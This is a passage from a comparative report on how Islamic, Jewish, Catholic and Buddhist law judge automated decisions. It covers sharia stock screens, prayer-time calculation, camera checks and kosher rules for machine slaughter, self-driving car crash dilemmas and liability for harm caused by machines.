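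Suppose a company has $400 million of interest-bearing debt and $1 billion of total assets. Its share price has fallen, so its market value averaged $2 billion over the past 36 months but only $1.25 billion over the past 12. It passes every other test.

| Screen | Debt ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI main series | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% | Fail |
| MSCI M-Series | 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20% | Pass |
| AAOIFI and FTSE Russell | 400 ÷ 1,250 = 32% | Fail |

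All the arithmetic is correct, but the answers differ because the screens divide the same debt by different figures. Under the screens that use market value, a falling share price can also make a company non-compliant without any new borrowing.

The Fiqh Council of North America describes the ratios as ijtihad. *How do you determine Shariah compliance*, a help page for the investing app Zoya, traces the 30% limit to a hadith in which the Prophet allowed Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas to leave a third of his wealth by will, but added that a third was a lot. That hadith is about bequests, however, and would support a limit of 33.33% at least as well as 30%. It also gives no reason to prefer market value to total assets as the denominator.

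Some of the rules seem to serve the index more than the law. MSCI admits a new company only if its debt ratio is 30% or less, but keeps an existing member up to 33.33%, and in some circumstances up to 35% in the main series. A new company with a ratio of 32% is therefore rejected, while an existing member with identical accounts can stay. This presumably keeps funds from having to buy and sell the same share every few months. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Shariah Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) describes a similar two-point tolerance in the rules it replaced that August. On the same day, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) changed the financial screens of its Dow Jones Islamic Market indices, in line with its sharia board's opinion. The old screens had capped debt at 33% of average market value over 24 months.

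Giving away the impermissible income is simple to automate. If $10 million of a company's $500 million total income comes from interest, MSCI multiplies each dividend by (500 − 10) ÷ 500 = 0.98. An investor who receives a $100 dividend owes $2 to charity.

### Calculating prayer times

The dawn prayer and the daily fast begin at first light, while the sun is still below the horizon. Software works out the sun's position from the date and the user's location. It has to correct for the earth's tilt and elliptical orbit, which can put a sundial more than 16 minutes ahead of a clock, according to PrayTime.info. These calculations are ordinary astronomy, but there is disagreement over how far below the horizon the sun is at first light.

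*Calculation Methods*, a reference page for prayer-time software, lists 15° for the Islamic Society of North America (ISNA), 18° for the Muslim World League and 19.5° for Egypt. The effect is easy to calculate for Cairo, at a latitude of 30°, on 21 March, when the sun is almost directly above the equator:

`sin(turn) = sin(chosen angle) ÷ cos(latitude)`

Here "turn" is the number of degrees the earth rotates between dawn and the moment when the sun's centre is level with the horizon. Each degree takes four minutes.

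| Authority | Chosen angle | Turn | Dawn before sunrise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISNA | 15° | 17.4° | 70 minutes |
| Muslim World League | 18° | 20.9° | 84 minutes |
| Egypt | 19.5° | 22.7° | 91 minutes |

In Cairo, ISNA's dawn comes 21 minutes after Egypt's. Someone who ate until ISNA's dawn would be eating during the fast by Egypt's reckoning, and someone who prayed at Egypt's dawn would be praying too early by ISNA's. A cautious person could satisfy both authorities by stopping eating at the earlier time and praying after the later one, and an app could easily display both times.

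Observation can narrow the range. *Questions on Prayer Schedule*, from the Saudi university KFUPM, defends the North American angle because people checked it against the sky in several places, while a questioner reports seeing dawn in eastern Australia at 13° or 14°. Authorities also revise their figures, as when the Umm al-Qura method, used in Mecca, went from 19° to 18.5° in December 2008. That method sets the night prayer at 90 minutes after the sunset prayer, or 120 minutes during Ramadan, so the software needs no angle for it.

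Muslims in a non-Muslim country asked Jordan's state fatwa body which angle was correct, because their mosques were divided between 15° and 18°. It told them to follow the officially recognised authority (General Iftaa' Department's *One must Rely on the Prayer Times* (2025)). Muslims can follow this advice only where such an authority exists. Islamic Network, which runs a prayer-time service for app developers, recommends the nearest authority's method but lets users adjust the result by a few minutes.

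### Cameras on the slaughter line

SYCUT, a Malaysian system, photographs the neck of each chicken after the cut. If the program can't find the gullet, it classes the bird as non-halal and marks it with a colour gun, and a worker takes it off the line. This check suits the Shafi'i rule on vessels but could reject birds that are lawful under Abu Hanifa's rule.

Nor Muhammad, Yusof and colleagues (2019), in *Esophagus Detection for Halal Classification in SYCUT*, tested the program on 265 images from one slaughterhouse and 1,800 from another. It found the gullet in 81.8% of birds at the first and 55.5% at the second. The main problem was the view, because the neck had often turned away from the camera or something was covering the cut:

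| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Gullet visible to a person | 85.6% | 59.3% |
| Program finds a visible gullet | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Both together | 81.8% | 55.5% |

A second camera improved overall performance by 20% on one side of the bird but by only 2% on the other.

These results measure only false alarms, because the researchers assumed that every bird had been cut correctly. At the second plant's false-alarm rate, a line processing 10,000 birds an hour would reject 4,450 lawful chickens an hour. The test did not measure how many badly cut birds the camera would miss, which matters more to the person eating them.

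*Halalnet* (Elfakharany, Yusof and colleagues, 2019) used 737 images of correctly cut birds but only 30 of badly cut ones. Its neural network compares two photographs and estimates whether both belong to the same class. It classified 96.5% of 256 test pairs correctly. In seven of its nine errors, it classified a matching pair as different, and in the other two it classified a halal and a non-halal bird as the same. The team reserved 15% of the images for testing, so the test pairs probably reused about five images of badly cut birds. The team photographed the bad cuts away from the conveyor to avoid disrupting production. They trained the network on some images with the background removed, but also on the originals, so it may have learned to recognise the setting.

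Other cameras check the stunning. Lin (2025), in *Development and Implementation of an IoT-Enabled Smart Poultry Slaughtering System*, trained a model on 1,024 images from a slaughterhouse in Taiwan, using brainwave readings to help label them. Average precision, a score that combines false alarms and misses, was 99% for stunned birds and 89% for unstunned ones. Lin built the system for animal welfare, so it distinguishes unconscious birds from conscious ones. A halal plant also needs to check that unconscious birds are still alive, and this model has no category for dead birds.

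*Artificial intelligence in poultry processing* (Tushar and Mostafa, 2026) reviews a camera system for checking stunning, with a reported accuracy of 98.06%. Its developers expanded 2,319 photographs to 27,828 by making altered copies before dividing them into training and test sets. Versions of the same photograph could therefore appear in both sets, which would inflate the score. The review's best commercial evidence is for food safety. A spectral camera inspected more than 100,000 carcasses on a working line and correctly classified over 96% of the unwholesome ones, but it did not check whether the slaughter was halal.

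Plants can also monitor the stunning equipment. *Halal Criteria Versus Conventional Slaughter Technology* reports that Malaysia's religious authority recommends stunning chickens of 2.4 to 2.7 kg at 2.5 to 10.5 volts for three to five seconds. A controller can enforce those limits exactly, but the current through each bird will still vary.

### What a 1% miss rate means

Suppose the blade cuts 500 of 10,000 birds badly in an hour, the lower end of ul Haq's estimate. Suppose also that a camera misses 1% of the bad cuts and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, which is better than either Malaysian system achieved.

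| | Camera rejects | Camera passes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 badly cut birds | 495 | 5 |
| 9,500 properly cut birds | 95 | 9,405 |

Five unlawful birds get through every hour, or 40 in an eight-hour shift. If "1%" instead meant 1% of all birds on the line, 100 would get through every hour. The worker who handles the rejected birds receives 590 an hour, about one every six seconds.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The camera in this example is 99% accurate, but a camera that passed every bird would still be 95% accurate while missing all 500 bad cuts.

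Jurists have set an explicit tolerance for impermissible income, but a certifier would need a separate ruling on missed birds. Under the Hanafi rule on mixed meat, a whole batch is forbidden once half of it is unlawful, and five missed birds in 10,000 is far below that threshold. But each of the five is still unlawful, and nobody can tell which they are.

Riaz, Irshad and Haider (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Religious Certification*, report that a poultry processor in Southeast Asia used cameras and software to raise its accuracy in detecting non-compliance from 93% to 99.5%. They do not name the company or say how many birds it checked, and "accuracy" could refer to missed violations or false alarms. This is weak evidence for such a large improvement.

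### Reading labels and tracing ingredients

A halal scanner app reads the text in a photograph of a food label, separates the ingredients and looks each one up in a database. *HalalBench* (Arief, 2026) tested four text-reading programs on 36 real photographs. The best found 26% of the ingredients, and only 17% of the names it returned were correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.193 out of 1. Allowing up to two wrong characters in each name raised the score only to 0.234. All four programs scored zero on Japanese labels, though the test included only two such labels.

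The most dangerous error is to leave an ingredient out of the verdict without telling the user. This may happen if the program reads "gelatin" as "Gelaton" and finds no match in the database. A safer app would show "unknown" whenever it couldn't identify a word. MSCI applies the same principle to shares by excluding any company that discloses too little to be screened.

Arief runs a scanner app himself, but such low scores don't help promote it. He also cites the developers of another scanner, HALALCheck, who reported 98% accuracy on English labels photographed in even lighting. The two results are compatible because small print, curved packets and several languages side by side caused many of the failures in his test. He did not test multimodal language models, which read photographs directly and would probably do much better.

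Even software that reads an ingredient label perfectly may not be able to tell whether the food is halal. The code E441 means gelatine, but it doesn't show whether the gelatine came from a pig or a cow. DNA tests can sometimes identify the animal, and chemical tests can measure traces of alcohol in a flavouring. But certifiers disagree about how much alcohol is acceptable, so the same flavouring can pass one standard and fail another.

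Alourani and Khan (2024), in *A Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence based System for Halal Food Traceability*, propose tracking food through the supply chain with a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This would help against forged certificates, but not if a supplier entered false information at the start, or if halal meat touched pork in a lorry and nobody recorded it.

### The people who handle the exceptions

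Riaz and colleagues want software to supply evidence and religious scholars to keep the final decision, with a separate set of rules for each certifier. How much protection this gives depends on what the scholars check. Every quarter, MSCI's sharia advisers compare the list of shares in the index with MSCI's screening reports, and certify the index if the two match. Because the certificate depends only on this comparison, the advisers would notice a company that had failed the screen but stayed in the index, but would miss a wrong debt figure.

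A person checking birds on a slaughter line has seconds rather than months. *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods*, a review of inspection systems, favours cameras that direct a human inspector's attention to particular carcasses, but warns that results from a single plant are not enough and that the effect of false alarms needs testing. One worker could hardly recheck 590 rejected birds an hour carefully, so a plant would need either more staff or fewer false alarms and bad cuts.

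*The relationship between halal and technology* (Ahmed and Laeba, 2018) argues that engineers should build halal requirements into machines from the start, so that scholars don't have to find justifications for equipment already in use. The Malaysian trials give a practical reason to do this. At the second plant, no program could have found the gullet in 41% of the photographs, but a line designed to hold each neck facing the camera might have made most of those photographs usable.

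## How do other religions treat the same two cases?

Jewish authorities disagree among themselves about the self-driving car crash, much as Muslim jurists do, but they are far stricter about slaughter by machine. Catholic moral theology has a four-part test that a swerve could pass, but no rules about who slaughters an animal. The main Buddhist proposal gives AI a goal but no way to choose between one death and another.

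### Handing over one person to save a group

Halakha, or Jewish law, has a standard case for sacrificing one life for many. Armed men surround a group of travellers and threaten to kill them all unless they hand over one of them. The rule is that they must all die rather than hand anyone over. The Tosefta, an early collection of rabbinic law, makes an exception if the attackers name the person they want. According to Nevins (2019), Rabbi Judah went further and allowed the sacrifice if everyone was in danger. The law committee of Conservative Judaism approved Nevins's ruling, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, by 18 votes to none.

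Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, was stricter. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham explains in *Dilemmas in Matters of Human Life* that, in Maimonides' view, the group may hand over even a named person only if he already deserves death.

The reasoning behind such rulings comes from a story about the Talmudic rabbi Rava. A man told him that the ruler of his town had ordered him to kill someone or die. Rava told him to accept death, and asked what made him think his blood was redder than the other man's. The *Lechem Mishneh*, a later commentary on Maimonides, points out that this reason seems to fail in the case of the travellers, because the person they refuse to hand over will die anyway. It answers that the attackers might change their minds.

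That answer is weak if the aim is to save the most lives. With ten travellers and a probability *p* that the attackers relent, refusing costs fewer lives on average only if:

`10 × (1 − p) < 1, so p > 0.9`

It works better from the point of view of the person the attackers would take. He keeps whatever chance he has only if the group refuses to hand him over.

Abraham reads the rule as a public refusal to give in to terror, not as a way to save lives. Maimonides placed it among the foundations of the faith, with the duty to sanctify God's name. Nobody makes demands in a car crash, so on this reading the rule doesn't apply there. Abraham also objects to using it to stop surgeons from separating conjoined twins when both would otherwise die. He says all the major authorities forbid the operation, but Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading Orthodox authority in the United States, permitted one in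 Philadelphia in 1977.

### Diverting the arrow

Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1957), known as the Hazon Ish after the title of his books, considered a case much closer to the crash. Someone sees an arrow (often a missile in modern retellings) flying towards many people and can divert it so that it kills only one. The Hazon Ish distinguished this from handing over a traveller, which he considered a cruel act of killing that only happens to save the others. He saw diverting the arrow as by nature an act of rescue, with the one death as a side effect.

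*From the Tree of Knowledge and the Golem of Prague* (Goltz, Zeleznikow and Dowdeswell, 2020) presents this as a firm permission. It adds that a driver reportedly brought the question to the Hazon Ish after his brakes failed and he killed a person on the pavement by turning away from a group. But in the passage that Abraham quotes, the Hazon Ish says only that "it may be" permitted. The hedge matters for a self-driving car because a programmer has to either allow the turn or forbid it.

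Rabbi Eliezer Waldenburg considered a driver in the same position and held that the driver must stay passive "at all costs", because turning the wheel would cause a death even if the driver only meant to save people. In the earlier example of three people in the car's lane and one in the next, Waldenburg's rule would keep the car in its lane, with 2.7 expected deaths. The Hazon Ish's reasoning would probably allow the swerve, with 0.6 expected deaths.

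The idea of rescue does not determine how many lives justify a diversion. Abraham notes that, taken literally, it would let someone save one person by sending the arrow towards ten. He answers that nobody would call that a rescue, which is surely right, but it means that whether an act is a rescue depends partly on the numbers. He is less clear about diverting the arrow from one person to another. He first says that nobody may act, and later that the diversion would still count as rescue.

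Some Jewish thinkers reject counting lives altogether. Goltz and colleagues quote Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, who argued that each life has infinite value, so the loss of a hundred is no greater than the loss of one. This powerfully expresses the worth of a person, but it would make a very bad cost function. If a death is infinitely bad, so is a 1% chance of one, and the car would have no reason to prefer that to a 99% chance, or even to brake.

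### From the driver to the car

Abraham concludes that a programmer has the same status as a driver, so engineers may program whatever a driver would be allowed to do. The dispute between Waldenburg and the Hazon Ish therefore also applies to software, as does the distinction between acting and staying passive, though that distinction is weaker for a programmer than for a driver.

Goltz and colleagues side with the Hazon Ish. They would let a car kill a smaller number to save a larger one, but forbid it to consider age, sex, ethnicity, wealth or criminal record. They do consider fault, so a car may not swerve into a pedestrian to avoid a drunk driver. They also say that a car that can't avoid harming someone should shut down or take the path of least resistance. This conflicts with saving the larger number, because a car that shuts down with three people in front of it will hit all three.

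Their treatment of the passenger is harder to defend. They would permit a car to swerve into a pedestrian to save its driver, but not to swerve into a barrier and kill the driver to save a pedestrian. They justify both results on the grounds that killing is wrong only when the intention is to do wrong. That principle would excuse almost any swerve. The first result is also hard to reconcile with Rava's rule, which they accept elsewhere in the paper.

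Abraham reaches a more consistent position from the Tosafot, medieval commentaries on the Talmud. They discuss a falling man who will kill the person beneath him unless he turns aside and dies himself. He need not turn, and Abraham says most authorities would forbid him to, because the other person's blood is no redder than his. By the same reasoning, a car with one life at stake on each side should not swerve to save either the passenger or the pedestrian.

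Nevins starts from another Talmudic case, in which two travellers have enough water for only one to reach safety. Ben Petora said they should share it and die together. Rabbi Akiva said the one who holds the flask may drink, because "your life precedes the life of your fellow". Nevins tentatively concludes that a car should put its occupants first, while sparing bystanders whenever possible. He acknowledges that Rava's reasoning might instead require the car to turn away from a pedestrian even if that kills the passenger.

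Akiva's rule seems a poor basis for a crash rule, because its traveller keeps his own water, while a car that protects its passenger may run someone over. Rabbi Ephraim Oshry drew this distinction in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust, holding that people may save themselves even if it passively endangers others, but may not actively kill. On that basis he justified Jewish officials who gave work permits to half the ghetto's workers, although this made the other half more likely to die.

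### The golem and legal personhood

The golem of Jewish legend is an artificial man whom a sage brings to life by mystical means. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi (1660–1718) asked whether a golem could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten for communal prayer, and concluded that it could not. In the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira returns a golem to dust, and Ashkenazi reasoned that Zeira would not have destroyed it if it could have served. His son Jacob Emden compared a golem to an animal in human form. But Gershon Hanokh Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic rabbi, thought that a truly intelligent golem would have the legal status of a man and could join the quorum.

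Goltz and colleagues use these stories to argue against legal personhood for machines, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property and appear in court. They worry about how machine personhood would affect people. Drivers who hand over one decision after another get used to being passive, and people become moral agents partly by making choices and answering for them. So they want people and existing legal bodies to keep legal control of AI, and human beings to take the final moral responsibility. Their argument doesn't depend on machines lacking souls or consciousness, and they leave open whether machines might one day have them.

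The worry is reasonable, but it applies more to delegating decisions to machines than to granting them personhood. A car that is legally property can still make every decision on a journey, and its passengers will become just as passive. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and people have not stopped making moral choices. Withholding personhood would keep a human answerable in law but would do little to keep drivers practised in moral judgement.

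### A knife on a wheel

In kosher slaughter (shechita), the main question about a machine is whether human force makes the cut. Hadran's *Chullin 16*, a translation of one page of the Talmud, begins with two traditions that contradict each other. One validates slaughter with a knife attached to a wheel, and the other does not. The rabbis offer two ways to reconcile them:

- The valid slaughter used a potter's wheel, which a person turns with a pedal, and the invalid one used a waterwheel.
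- Both used a waterwheel. Someone released the water, and the animal that died on the wheel's first turn is valid because that turn came directly from the person's act. By the second turn, the water was moving the wheel by itself.

Rav Pappa applied the same test to homicide. Someone who ties up a man and releases water onto him is liable for murder if the water strikes him directly ("first force"). If the victim is further away and the water flows on by itself before reaching him ("second force"), the death is only an indirect result, and whoever released the water is exempt.

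The same test therefore creates opposite incentives in this report's two cases. A slaughterhouse that wants kosher meat has to keep the person as close to the cut as possible, while anyone who wants to escape blame for a death has a reason to put more machinery between themselves and the death.

Jewish law requires human force for slaughter, but not intention. OU Torah's *2,503. The Ramifications of Not Requiring Intention* explains that if a knife falls and cuts an animal's throat perfectly, the slaughter is invalid, because the Torah's words "You shall slaughter" require a person to do it. But the Talmud, in Sefaria's edition, discusses someone who throws a knife at a wall and accidentally slaughters an animal on the way. The sages rejected this slaughter, but Rabbi Natan accepted it, and the law follows him.

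The blessing matters much less in Jewish slaughter than the name of God does in the Muslim debate. Maimonides permitted the meat even if the slaughterer deliberately left the blessing out. The difficulty in automating Jewish slaughter is therefore making 10,000 cuts an hour by human force, rather than saying 10,000 invocations.

### What an automated kosher line would need

The *Shulchan Aruch*, the sixteenth-century code that most Orthodox Jews follow, permits slaughter with a knife on a wheel that a person turns by hand or foot. If someone releases water that turns the wheel, the slaughter is acceptable only after the fact, and a cut on the second rotation is not acceptable at all, according to Torah Judaism's translation, *Yoreh Deah Siman 7 Seif 1*. *Simlah Chadasha*, an eighteenth-century manual for slaughterers, is stricter. According to *halacha* (2017), a personal blog post, it accepts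 any wheel only after the fact, partly because the cut is difficult to make correctly. It also requires a Jew to power the wheel or to release the water very close to it.

An automatic poultry blade is well outside these limits. A disc that turns 1,000 times a minute and cuts a bird every 0.36 seconds makes six full turns between birds, so even if pressing the switch counts as releasing the water, only the first bird could die on the first turn. A permission that applies only after the fact is also of little use to a factory, which has to plan its method in advance.

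| Design | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Blade spins all day | Later turns of the waterwheel | Invalid |
| A person presses a button for each bird, and the blade turns once | Releasing the water | At best valid after the fact |
| A person drives the blade with a pedal, and software sets its height | Potter's wheel | Valid under the *Shulchan Aruch* |
| A machine moves a person's hand | A modern ruling on this case | Invalid |

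The ruling in the last row comes from *Human Involvement in Writing Sacred Texts*, a short answer by a rabbi at an Israeli religious court. He was asked mainly about Torah scrolls, but says that in slaughter too, the person merely held the object, so the machine performed the act. The other rows are analogies that a rabbi could reject. Rabbis disagree even about scrolls. Rabbi Menachem Perl, who heads an Israeli institute for technology and Jewish law, told The Jewish Press (2020) that a robot could write a kosher scroll under certain conditions.

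A machine would also have to make the right kind of cut. Grandin's *The rules of Shechita for performing a proper cut during kosher slaughter* lists five rules, including never pausing or pressing the blade into the throat. A spinning disc doesn't pause, but a conveyor that pushes a neck against it may well break the rule against pressing. The rabbis had a similar worry about a knife fixed in a wall with the animal above it, although Rav Pappa was less concerned about birds because they are light.

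Stunning is also a difficulty, because an electric shock or a bolt to the head is likely to make an animal unfit to be kosher by damaging its brain, as the Jewish Chronicle's *Is it more humane to stun animals before slaughter?* explains. Feinstein saw no objection in principle to anaesthetic gas, because the animal need not be conscious. A kosher line could not use the electrified bath, so the machine would have to aim its blade at the throats of struggling birds. Engineers could perhaps solve that with cameras and better restraints, but a person would still have to supply the force.

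### The doctrine of double effect

Catholic moral theology has long dealt with acts that save one person and harm another. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued that killing an attacker in self-defence can be permissible because the defender intends to survive, and the death is a second effect outside that intention. Later theologians developed this into the doctrine of double effect. *According to Whose Morals?* lists four conditions, which can be tested on the swerve from three people to one:

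1. **The act must be good or neutral in itself.** Turning a steering wheel is neutral.
2. **The agent must foresee the harm without intending it.** The aim is to miss the three, and everyone would be relieved if the fourth person escaped.
3. **The harm must not be the means to the good.** The swerve would save the three just as well if the next lane were empty.
4. **There must be a proportionate reason.** The swerve reduces expected deaths from 2.7 to 0.6.

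The doctrine would therefore permit the swerve but not require it. It would normally forbid pushing a man off a bridge to stop a tram, because the plan fails if he isn't there. This is close to the Hazon Ish's distinction between rescue and killing, and stricter than the principle Goltz and colleagues adopt, which is based only on intention.

*According to Whose Morals?* doubts that engineers could teach a vehicle a command such as "never intentionally kill an innocent person". They could do part of this by testing the third condition in simulation, running the manoeuvre again without the bystander. If the others still survive, the program was not using the bystander to save them. A car that steered into a cyclist because the impact would slow it down would fail this test.

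The fourth condition gives engineers much less guidance because it doesn't specify how large the benefit must be. Saving three people when one dies as a result probably qualifies, but reducing expected deaths from 0.61 to 0.60 hardly does, and a programmer would have to set the threshold somewhere in between.

Catholics also disagree about what counts as a means. In 1884 the Vatican's Holy Office ruled that Catholic schools could not safely teach that a doctor may crush a fetus's skull to save the mother. The Catholic philosophers Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis later argued that the doctor need not intend the fetus's death, only the change in the skull's size. By that reasoning, someone could also say that the man on the bridge has to block the tram but doesn't have to die. Nevins objects more simply that the intention makes little difference to the person on the track.

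The doctrine assesses a person's intention, and a car has none in the ordinary sense, so the doctrine has to apply to the people who choose the crash rule. Pope Leo XIV took a similar view on 30 October 2026 when, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Nobody can supervise a swerve that takes half a second, so for cars, oversight could only mean checking the rule beforehand and its results afterwards. Nevins also reaches a similar conclusion from Jewish law, writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his ruling, that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death.

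### The bodhisattva vow

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor, Olaf Witkowski and colleagues propose building AI around the bodhisattva vow, a Mahayana Buddhist commitment to free all sentient beings from suffering. The vow has four parts: to liberate all beings, end every form of suffering, master endless ways of practising the Buddha's teaching, and reach full enlightenment. They define intelligence as care and measure it by how far an agent's concern extends in space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over a few minutes, while a person can work for people not yet born. An AI built on the vow would keep extending its concern without limit.

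This is a goal for designers, but it is far from a decision procedure. A program would need a measure of suffering, a forecast of how each action changes it, and a rule for cases where helping one being hurts another. In the crash, the car cannot save all four people, and the vow covers them equally, so it gives no basis for choosing which way to turn.

Other Buddhist texts come closer to the question. In the *Skill in Means Sutra*, a ship's captain learns that a robber on board plans to murder 500 merchants. The captain kills him to save the merchants and to spare the robber the consequences of murdering them. Like al-Shatibi's remark about a brigand, the story doesn't support killing an innocent pedestrian, because the robber is guilty.

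### Numbers and agents compared

| Tradition | May a car kill one person to save several? | Must a person do the killing when an animal is slaughtered? |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic | No by al-Ghazali's ruling on the ship, yes on the welfare-based reading | Yes, but many jurists let a person act through a machine |
| Jewish | No for Waldenburg, perhaps for the Hazon Ish | Yes, by direct human force |
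| Catholic | Yes, if the swerve meets all four conditions | No rule |
| Buddhist | No settled rule | No ritual requirement |

Most of these positions give some weight to the number of lives at stake, but usually only after someone has decided what kind of act the swerve is. The Hazon Ish asks whether it is a rescue, and the doctrine of double effect depends on whether the death is a means of saving others. Utilitarians skip this step. A program could follow the Hazon Ish or double effect by ruling out some manoeuvres and then counting the lives at stake in the rest, as in Elmahjub's combination of duty and welfare.

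The traditions differ more over agency. A Muslim jurist can treat a blade's cut as the act of the person who set the blade in motion, by the same reasoning that lets a hunter eat what his dog catches. The Talmudic rule is narrower, since a person who sets a waterwheel in motion may no longer count as the slaughterer by its second turn.

Buddhist ethics, like Islamic law, attributes a machine's killing to the person who operates it. In the Theravada commentaries of the fifth-century monk Buddhaghosa, killing requires a living being, the knowledge that it is alive, the intention to kill, an effort, and a resulting death. The effort can be giving an order or setting a trap. An operator who starts an automatic blade would meet every condition. Many Muslim jurists hold that this link between the operator and the cut makes the chicken lawful to eat, but for a Buddhist it means that the operator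 has broken the first precept, against killing, with every bird on the line.

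## Who is answerable when a machine decides?

Muslim jurists agree that a person has to answer for what a machine does, because a machine cannot be a mukallaf (a legally accountable person). They find it harder to say which person. When a self-driving car kills someone, the candidates include its owner, passenger and maker, and classical law offers more than one analogy for choosing among them. For religious rulings, fatwa bodies want a qualified jurist to be answerable. Several of them also encourage jurists to use AI, so a jurist could have to answer for opinions that software wrote and he merely approved.

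### Why a machine is not a mukallaf

Jurists tie accountability to understanding. A well-known hadith exempts sleepers until they wake, children until they come of age and the insane until they recover, because none of them can grasp what God requires. According to another hadith, the worth of an act depends on the intention behind it. A machine that turns a steering wheel has no intention in this sense, and God will not reward or punish it.

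Olalekan (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability*, argues that a robot's sensors give it some awareness of its surroundings, but probably too little to make it accountable for harm. This argument from understanding gets weaker as machines improve, and a current language model can explain the duties of prayer better than many adults. Better software does not weaken the argument from God's judgment, because it brings a machine no closer to an afterlife. The computer scientist Muhammad Ahmad relies on this second argument in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*. He holds that every morally significant act must be traceable to a mukallaf who bears responsibility before God, and that an algorithm's recommendation only makes that person harder to find.

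A machine is not a mukallaf, but that doesn't settle who pays for the damage it causes. A child who breaks a neighbour's window commits no sin, yet the cost is still owed from the child's property. Classical jurists also allowed property to belong to the public treasury, which is not a mukallaf either. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves open whether AI may have legal personality and recommends a study of the question. If jurists decided that it may, a car could perhaps hold an insurance fund and owe money from it, though somebody would still have to answer to God for putting the car on the road.

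### Direct and indirect causes

The Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, condensed the Hanafi law of liability into a few maxims. People who cause harm directly must pay for it even if they didn't mean to, while those who cause it indirectly pay only if they did something wrong. When one person causes harm directly and another contributes indirectly, the person who caused it directly is liable.

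The standard example is a man who digs a well in a public road without permission. If a traveller falls in, the digger is liable because he had no right to dig there. If he digs the well on his own land and a trespasser falls in, he is not liable. If someone pushes the traveller into the well in the road, the person who pushed him is liable instead of the digger.

A fault in a car's software is more like digging the well than pushing someone into it, because a programmer made the fault earlier and somewhere else. The car hits the victim but cannot owe compensation, so a jurist has to look past it to the people involved, as Rahmani did with the electric current in a slaughter machine. Usually those people are only indirect causes, and the case depends on which of them did something wrong.

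### From animals to cars

Olalekan, a researcher at a Nigerian tribunal, reaches liability by qiyas. His original case is harm done by an animal used for transport. Both the animal and the car react to their surroundings, and neither has the capacity to be liable, so the person in charge of it pays. He draws on several classical rulings:

- A rider is liable for injuries the animal causes, because the rider controls it.
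- Whoever accompanies an animal is liable for what it damages, even someone who hired or stole it. Olalekan takes this from Zakariyya al-Ansari, a Shafi'i jurist who died around 1520.
- If a third person goads the animal into doing harm, that person is liable.
- In the Hanafi and Maliki schools, the owner of a dangerous animal is liable if a neighbour had warned him about it and he let it loose anyway.

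By analogy, an owner, hirer, borrower, thief or hacker could be liable for harm caused by a self-driving car. Olalekan also holds the maker liable for errors in design, manufacture and instructions. He classes self-driving cars with tame animals and military drones with wild ones.

The analogy is harder to apply when nobody is with the animal. According to one hadith, injuries caused by animals create no liability, and Hanafi jurists conclude that the owner of an animal that breaks loose owes nothing, by day or by night. Olalekan nevertheless says that an owner is liable for a car that travels without him, and does not explain why the car is treated differently.

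He could have argued that an owner sends the car out, whereas an animal that breaks loose leaves against its owner's wishes. Under the *Hidaya*'s rule for animals that people send out, a man who drives one onto the road is liable for what it hits straight away, but his liability ends if the animal turns off by itself, unless it had no other way to go. Applied literally to a car, the rule would end the owner's liability at the first junction. That would be absurd, because a car turns to reach the address its owner entered, not on impulse as an animal does.

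Control is a more serious difficulty. Jurists hold the rider liable because he controls the reins, but a passenger in a robotaxi can do little more than choose a destination. Under al-Ansari's rule, the passenger might be liable as the hirer for a crash he could not have prevented.

Another classical case fits faulty software better. Hanafi jurists discussed a wall that begins to lean over a public road. If someone asks the owner to pull it down and he has time to do so but doesn't, he is liable if it then falls and kills a passer-by. Asking a tenant has no legal effect, because a tenant has no right to demolish the wall. Like software, a wall has no impulses and can develop a defect without anyone noticing. Liability also follows the power to repair, which for software nearly always belongs to the maker. The hirer would therefore not be liable under the wall rule, though he would be under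 the rule for animals.

### A software fault kills a pedestrian

Suppose a car is driving home empty after taking its owner to work. A week earlier, the maker sent out an update that causes the program to discard any object it can't classify consistently. A man crosses the road wheeling a bicycle. The program classes him as a pedestrian, then as a bicycle, then as neither, and the car hits him without braking. Nobody intended his death, so jurists would treat it as an accident. Who pays depends on what happened before the crash:

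| What happened | Who is probably liable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The maker never tested the update on people with bicycles | The maker | An indirect cause, but a negligent one |
| The maker sent a repair, and the owner refused to install it | The owner | She had a warning and the power to act |
| A hacker altered the program | The hacker | He resembles a person who goads an animal |
| No competent test would have found the fault | Nobody, if liability requires a wrong | Every cause is indirect and blameless |

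The victim's family cannot tell these cases apart without the car's records, which the maker holds. Olalekan notes that, for this reason, a robot will need a memory of its own operation. A court would also need the test records to find out what the engineers knew, since the car's log shows only what the program did.

In the last row, the family gets nothing, although a car killed a man who was crossing the road. Olalekan proposes takaful, a form of mutual insurance that many jurists accept in place of commercial insurance. Buyers would pay into a fund when they buy their cars, and the fund would compensate people the cars harm. He would also let a legislature protect makers from lawsuits if the technology's benefits outweigh its harms, as long as the makers take due care and the protection ends once the cars are nearly harmless.

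Classical law already spread the cost of accidents, since the payment for an accidental killing fell mainly on the killer's paternal relatives, usually over three years. But the fund in Olalekan's plan could be too cheap to influence anyone. If a million cars killed 30 people a year and each family received $100,000, the fund would need $3 per car each year. Without the threat of a lawsuit, a maker would have little financial reason to run the missing test. The condition of due care would help only if someone investigated each crash.

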